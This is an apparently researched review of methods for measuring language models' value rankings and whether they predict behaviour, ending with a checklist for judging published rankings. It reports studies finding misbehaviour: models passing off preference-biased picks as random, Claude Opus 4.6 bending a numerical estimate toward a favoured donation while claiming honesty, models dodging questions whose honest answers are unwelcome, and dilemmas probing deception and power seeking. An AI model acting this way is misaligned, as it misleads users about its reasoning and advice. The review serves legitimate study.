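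The test that changes least from the original measurement is to predict the model's choices on pairs left out of the fit. Zhou and Ackerman (June 2026) fitted Thurstonian scores to the choices of seven language models, separately for religions, animal species, countries and policies. The scores predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and 88.9% in the worst case. For three of the four subjects, each outcome combined a group with a number, such as saving 1,000 people from a named country or 60 giant pandas. A model that prefers saving more lives will choose predictably in many of these pairs, so the high accuracy may be weak evidence of how firmly the models rank the groups themselves.

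Larger changes call for a measure of how much of the ranking carries over. Suppose q<sub>ij</sub> is the share of new tasks in which the model favours value *i* over value *j*. The experimenter can keep the original latent scores and fit a single number *b*:

ln(q<sub>ij</sub>/(1 − q<sub>ij</sub>)) = b(u<sub>i</sub> − u<sub>j</sub>).

A *b* of 1 means that the gaps between values are as large in the new tasks as in the original choices, and a *b* of 0 means that the ranking predicts nothing about the new tasks. In the running example, a *b* of 0.5 would mean that the model favours harm avoidance over fairness 74% of the time instead of 89%, and the stronger of two neighbouring values 59% of the time instead of 67%. The four values would keep the same order, so a rank correlation would be 1 and would not show the change.

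### Ratings, choices and free text

Models' answers to value questionnaires only weakly predict their choices in concrete situations. Huang and colleagues compared models' questionnaire scores for ten values with how often the models chose each value in everyday situations, and found an average correlation of 0.32 across ten models. The correlation was 0.41 for the 47 people who took versions of the same two tests, so the mismatch is not unique to models. But the questionnaire and the situations differ in content as well as format, and either difference could lower the correlation.

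Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, separated format from content by using the same situations throughout. The study, from August 2026, took 5,144 situations from four existing collections, covering everyday dilemmas, moral choices and conflicts about AI. Each situation came with two or five written responses. The researchers tested 35 configurations of open-weight models, where a configuration is a model together with its prompt format and settings. Fifteen of them were base models, which have no training in following instructions. Each configuration had four jobs:

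1. Rate each written response on its own, using one of six phrases.
2. Choose between the responses two at a time, in both orders.
3. Write a short answer without seeing any responses.
4. Choose between its own answer and each written response, in both orders.

To test whether ratings predict choices, the researchers gave each choice 1 point if the model picked the response it had rated higher, 0 if it picked the lower-rated one, and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. They could calculate this for only 17 of the 35 configurations, because the other 18 did not give enough usable answers. The median score was 0.728, where 0.5 would mean no relationship. Agreement was weakest, at 0.62, in the collection of long social situations with five responses each.

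Ten of the 17 configurations met all the conditions that the researchers had set in advance. These included readable answers to at least 80% of the prompts in every collection, a significant result after correcting for multiple tests, and no dependence on a single collection. The other seven must have failed because of missing answers or weak significance, since all 17 configurations scored above 0.5 in all four collections. Their failures are therefore weaker evidence against the relationship than choices that went against the ratings would have been.

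The free answers matched the ratings and choices less well than those two matched each other. The researchers used a program to label each response with Schwartz's ten values, then ranked the values separately for ratings, choices and free answers. Across the configurations with complete data, the median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers.

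Some of this drop probably comes from the labelling. Ratings and choices concern the same written responses, so they share the same labels and any errors in them. Each free answer needs a new label, and the main program found no value at all in 47% of them, while four alternative methods found one in at least 96%. Noise in either of two measurements lowers their correlation according to the formula

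observed correlation = true correlation × √(r<sub>1</sub>r<sub>2</sub>),

where r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> are the reliabilities of the measurements, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for none. If the reliability were 0.9 for the ratings and 0.4 for the labelled free answers, a true correlation of 0.73 would appear as 0.44. The published figures therefore do not show how much of the difference lies in the models.

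Option order influenced the choices in all 18 configurations that qualified for the test. Ten leaned towards option A and eight towards option B, and the share of A choices ranged from 39% to 66%. The median lean towards A was only 2 percentage points, partly because leans in opposite directions cancel out.

Models also strongly preferred their own answers to the written responses. On a scale from −1 (always picks the written response in both orders) to +1 (always picks its own answer in both orders), the median was +0.79, and all 17 eligible configurations were well above 0. So a model's free answer and its later choice are connected, but the connection may have little to do with values. A model may pick its own answer because the style is familiar, or because the answer combines the best parts of the options it was written to replace.

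### Why STONIC keeps three profiles

Chetvergov and colleagues do not average a model's ratings, choices and free answers into one value profile, as many studies do, because that would mean assuming that all three measure the same thing. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice. When it compared the responses in pairs, it chose a different one in all eight comparisons that included it. When it answered freely, it wrote about legal options, safety and regaining control. An average of the three would describe none of these answers and would hide which task produced which value.

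Under the STONIC rule, each kind of evidence supports only claims about what it measures. A rating shows what the model endorses when nothing competes with it, a choice shows what the model picks in that conflict, and a label on free text shows what a particular program found in that text. The researchers allow a claim that spans two formats only if it rests on the same situations, enough usable answers and stable results. No configuration met this standard for the value profiles, because the labelling program left too many texts without a value. The researchers keep the profiles separate because they lack evidence that the profiles agree, but this does not show that the profiles differ.

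This rule makes the results harder to use, since readers get three rankings instead of one. But a reader's purpose usually determines which ranking matters. Someone who wants to know what advice a model will write should look at the free answers, even if the ratings are more stable.

Choices a model makes alone may also fail to predict the choices it makes against an opponent. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how much weight models give to a partner's payoff and to the environment, first from one-off decisions of the kind economists use to measure preferences, then from strategic games. Both weights were higher in the one-off decisions, so predictions based only on those decisions would have overestimated how generously the models played the games.

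### Free answers to value conflicts

The situations in STONIC come from existing collections, so the experimenter cannot decide which values conflict. ConflictScope, a program that Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, creates the conflicts to order:

1. The experimenter supplies a set of values.
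2. The program draws two of them and generates a scenario in which a language model cannot fully serve both.
3. A language model writes a message from a user in that scenario, and the tested model replies freely.
4. The program evaluates which value the replies support and builds a ranking from the results.

Liu and colleagues also gave models the conflicts as multiple-choice questions. In free replies, the models gave less weight to protective values such as harmlessness, and more to personal values such as the user's autonomy, than they did in multiple-choice answers. A forced-choice ranking would therefore overstate how much these models prioritize protective values when they talk to a user.

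One possible reason a model's multiple-choice answers differ from its replies to users is that a multiple-choice question names both courses of action, which makes it look like a test of ethics and makes the harm hard to overlook. A user's message describes what the user wants, and the model may help without considering the alternative. In a free reply, the model can also help and add a warning, which a forced choice doesn't allow. Mazeika and colleagues found that free answers often matched the option with the highest fitted utility, but they asked what the model itself would do, so it wasn't responding to a user's request for help.

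Grading free replies introduces errors that forced choices do not have. Suppose a model favours harm avoidance over autonomy in 80% of its replies, and the grader assigns 10% of replies to the wrong value. The observed share is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, which lowers the odds from 4:1 to 2.8:1. Random grading errors like these shrink every gap without changing the ranking. A grader that counts every warning as a win for harm avoidance could change the ranking, so people should grade a sample of replies without knowing which model wrote them.

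Liu and colleagues also tested whether developers can change the ranking through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Detailed instructions on how to order the values improved agreement with the target ranking by 14%, which they describe as moderate success. A published ranking should therefore include the system prompt used, and a company that writes its preferred order into the prompt still has to check whether the model follows it.

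### Predicting risky behaviour

A ranking would be more useful for safety if it could predict behaviour that nobody has tested yet. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LitmusValues for this purpose. It takes 16 values from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models and ranks them by how a model acts in 3,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI system finds that another AI has manipulated its test results, but exposing the manipulation would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Each action is linked to one or more values, which win or lose together when the model chooses.

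The researchers also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly but first in the dilemmas. Across all 16 values, the rank correlations between the two methods were −0.12 and −0.32. With 16 items, a correlation must reach about 0.5 in either direction to be significant, so neither result is reliable evidence that the two rankings are related, even inversely.

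LitmusValues first relates values to risks within the dilemmas, using the ratio

P(risky behaviour | value linked to the chosen action) / P(risky behaviour | value not linked to it).

Choices linked to truthfulness were 78% less likely to involve power seeking (a ratio of 0.22), while choices linked to creativity were 2.89 times as likely to involve it. Choices linked to care were 69% more likely to involve deception, perhaps because the dilemmas often present a lie as a way to protect someone.

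These ratios are weak evidence that a ranking predicts what a model does, because the values and the risks are two sets of labels for the same actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and assigned both sets. It will rarely label an action both "truthful" and "deceptive", regardless of which model chose the action.

The stronger test uses HarmBench, a separate set of attempts to get models to help with misuse such as cybercrime and biological weapons. Chiu and colleagues correlated each value's rating with the published scores of 28 models, where a higher score means less harmful behaviour. Six of the 16 correlations were significant.

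| Value | Rank correlation with HarmBench score |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.51 |
| Truthfulness | 0.43 |
| Respect | 0.40 |
| Care | −0.48 |
| Learning | −0.49 |
| Sustainability | −0.55 |

With 16 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so six significant results suggest a real connection. But each estimate is rough. The 95% interval for privacy runs from about 0.17 to 0.74, and only the sustainability result would survive a strict correction for testing 16 values. Some of the 28 models are different sizes from the same family and share much of their training, so the set provides less evidence than 28 unrelated models would.

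The correlations also compare models with each other. They suggest that a model with an unusually high rating for privacy is somewhat more likely than other models to resist misuse, but they don't show which harmful requests it will accept. Companies that train hard against misuse may also train their models to protect privacy, which could explain the connection. A LitmusValues ranking can reasonably help decide which models to test first, but it cannot replace the tests.

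Besides the check in longer conversations, Tim tested a more direct prediction. He took requests that models sometimes refuse and added a mention of a value that the model ranked highly, to see whether this changed how often it refused. For example, Grok-4 ranked academic excellence highly, so a request for reasons why women are terrible drivers also mentioned doing well in a calculus exam. The rewriting generally had no effect on refusals. Tim suggests that training on refusals may work like a set of rules that override other values. This is also a hard test for the ranking to pass, because disparaging women drivers does nothing to promote academic excellence. A fairer test would use requests where refusing sacrifices the value the model favours.

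### Effort on a task

One test gives a model ordinary work, unlike the choices used to build the ranking, and checks whether it does better when success would lead to an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman used four writing tasks: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. They told the model that its text was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models then judged which version's text was better, seeing each pair in both orders but not the outcomes.

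If the judges found no difference on average, they would pick the text for the favoured outcome 50% of the time. The researchers made several other comparisons to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice the difference.

| First text against second text | Share of wins for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured outcome against unfavoured outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
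| Urgent request for effort against no request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer against "a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The favoured outcome made no reliable difference for any of the seven models on any task. Asking for effort clearly improved the texts in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Favoured outcomes could still have a small benefit, since the interval reaches 53.6%. A benefit of that size would be about an eighth of the effect of asking for effort, measured on the log-odds scale.

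Several simpler explanations do not fit the results. The request for effort improved the models' texts, so they were not already writing as well as they could. Larger gaps in utility did not bring larger gains, so the favoured outcomes were not too weak, at least within the range tested. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not produce better texts than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing essays did not help either.

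The models may have treated the sponsor as fictional. They did write worse texts when success in the same kind of competition would lead to harm, so they did not ignore the consequences of success. But the researchers chose harmful outcomes that companies had probably trained the models to avoid, and such training could take effect even if a model treats the scenario as fictional.

The seven models included GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They were recent in June 2026, but stronger models were already available. The judges were also all language models. However, asking for effort changed measurable features such as length and vocabulary, while the favoured outcomes had no such effect.

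Slama and colleagues (February 2026) also found that preferences had little effect on tasks with correct answers. They told five models that a correct answer to a reading question would earn a donation for a named recipient. One model was more accurate for recipients it preferred, with a rank correlation of 0.64 across 72 recipients, but its accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred to 89.5% for the most preferred. A correlation measures how regular a pattern is, not how large, so a report should also give the size of the difference. A second model showed a similar small effect, a third showed the opposite, and two showed no clear effect. On longer tasks that required tools, preferences made no detectable difference, but the experiment covered only ten recipients and could have missed a small effect.

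There is also evidence that a model's stated motivation is related to its effort. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate how motivated they were to do various tasks, from 0 to 100. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.33 with the quality of the work. However, the tasks differed, and one was to count to a billion. A model could both rate such a task low and do it badly because it is impossible, even if the model's motivation had no effect on the work. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task fixed.

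Nahum and colleagues found that adding a sentence to the prompt saying the work was meaningless reliably reduced models' effort, while adding promises or threats had mixed effects. Together with the effect of harmful outcomes, this suggests that a prompt can lower the quality of a model's work more easily than a promised reward can raise it. The clearest evidence against this is still the exploratory test by Betley and colleagues, in which models kept retrying a failing money transfer for recipients they favoured.

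### Priorities that guide decisions without acting as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences found in paired choices do not motivate models, and that preferences which look misaligned are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The first conclusion follows from their results, at least for the models and tasks they tested. The second needs a qualification, because a priority can affect people without making the model work harder. A judge who always puts privacy before free speech may write equally careful opinions in every case, but that priority still affects the verdicts.

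Slama and colleagues provide the best evidence for this distinction, because they tested decisions and effort in the same models. They had each model choose one recipient from every possible pair of the 72 recipients. In separate conversations, a user asked which of two recipients to donate to. The rank correlation between the model's preferences and its advice was 0.94 to 0.98. When the user instead asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91. The same preferences had almost no effect on how well the models answered reading questions.

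The advice test is close to the original preference question, though, because asking which recipient a user should choose is nearly the same as asking which one the model prefers. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to follow their preferences. Refusals are a better test because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts it took to get an answer about each recipient. All five models refused more often for lower-ranked recipients, with rank correlations from 0.57 to 0.83.

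This still does not prove that the preferences caused the refusals. A model may rank a controversial recipient low and also refuse because it was trained to avoid controversy. Refusals to answer the reading questions were also inconsistent across models. One model refused more often for recipients it ranked low, another for recipients it ranked high, and two never refused. Slama and colleagues think their results probably reflect associations learned in training rather than deliberate pursuit of goals. They also withheld the models' names, so readers cannot apply the results to a particular model.

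Betley and colleagues found that models' preferences influenced choices that should have been random. They asked models to pick randomly between two leisure activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. Several models, including those from OpenAI and Google, more often picked the activities they had rated higher in separate conversations, and they mostly presented these picks as random.

Another of their tests gave models something close to an incentive. Models had to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and the user promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In one case, the good cause would get the donation if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million, revised its assumptions several times while insisting that it was being honest, and settled on 36 million.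 Most of the models tested showed some bias of this kind.

Outcomes can therefore influence a model's work. In the giraffe test, the model could get the good outcome by choosing a different number, whereas in the writing competition it had to write a better text. This may explain why only one test found an effect. The outcomes also differed, since the causes in the giraffe test were simply good or bad and did not come from a ranking of the model's preferences. Running both tests with the same ranked outcomes would show whether the type of task explains the different results.

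A model's choices about which work to do also reveal priorities that direct questions might miss. Wang and colleagues let models pick which of two questions to answer and then had them answer it. All 20 models avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers estimated that models would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. A model could put honesty above kindness in every forced choice and still behave this way, since avoiding a question does not require a lie.

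A biased recommendation affects a person who relies on a model's advice in much the same way whether it comes from a goal or from a learned association. The source matters for predicting whether the model would work towards an outcome on its own initiative, and a ranking from forced choices is poor evidence of whether it would.

### A checklist for judging a published ranking

1. **Which model, when and how?** Look for the exact version, the date, the temperature, the system prompt and whether the model reasoned first. Without these, nobody can repeat the measurement or tell whether it still applies.
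2. **What does the ranking claim?** It may concern what the model describes as important, picks, does or works towards, and the evidence has to be of the same kind.
3. **What exactly did the model compare?** Read the items themselves. Check for labels that overlap, for quantities that decide the answer and for cases that are more severe for one value than for another.
4. **How many answers are there, and how many are missing?** Refusals and unreadable replies should appear separately for each item or pair.
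5. **Does the order of the options matter?** The results should show each order separately, not just the average.
6. **Do the error margins include wording?** Intervals should come from resampling whole wordings or cases.
7. **Did anyone test the choices for cycles before averaging them?** The test should use the observed choices, not the fitted scores, and cover items that are close together.
8. **What would a simple rule have predicted?** Compare the held-out accuracy with a rule such as "pick the first option" or "pick the larger number", and with the highest accuracy that the model's own consistency allows.
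9. **Does the ranking hold in the task where someone will use it?** A range of ranks across several tasks is more informative than one overall rank.
10. **Has it predicted anything except more answers of the same kind?** Look for the size of the effect as well as the correlation. If a study found no effect, it should also show that something else, such as a request for effort, could produce one.
11. **Can others check it?** The raw choices should be public, with the prompt, the order of the options and the full reply for each one.
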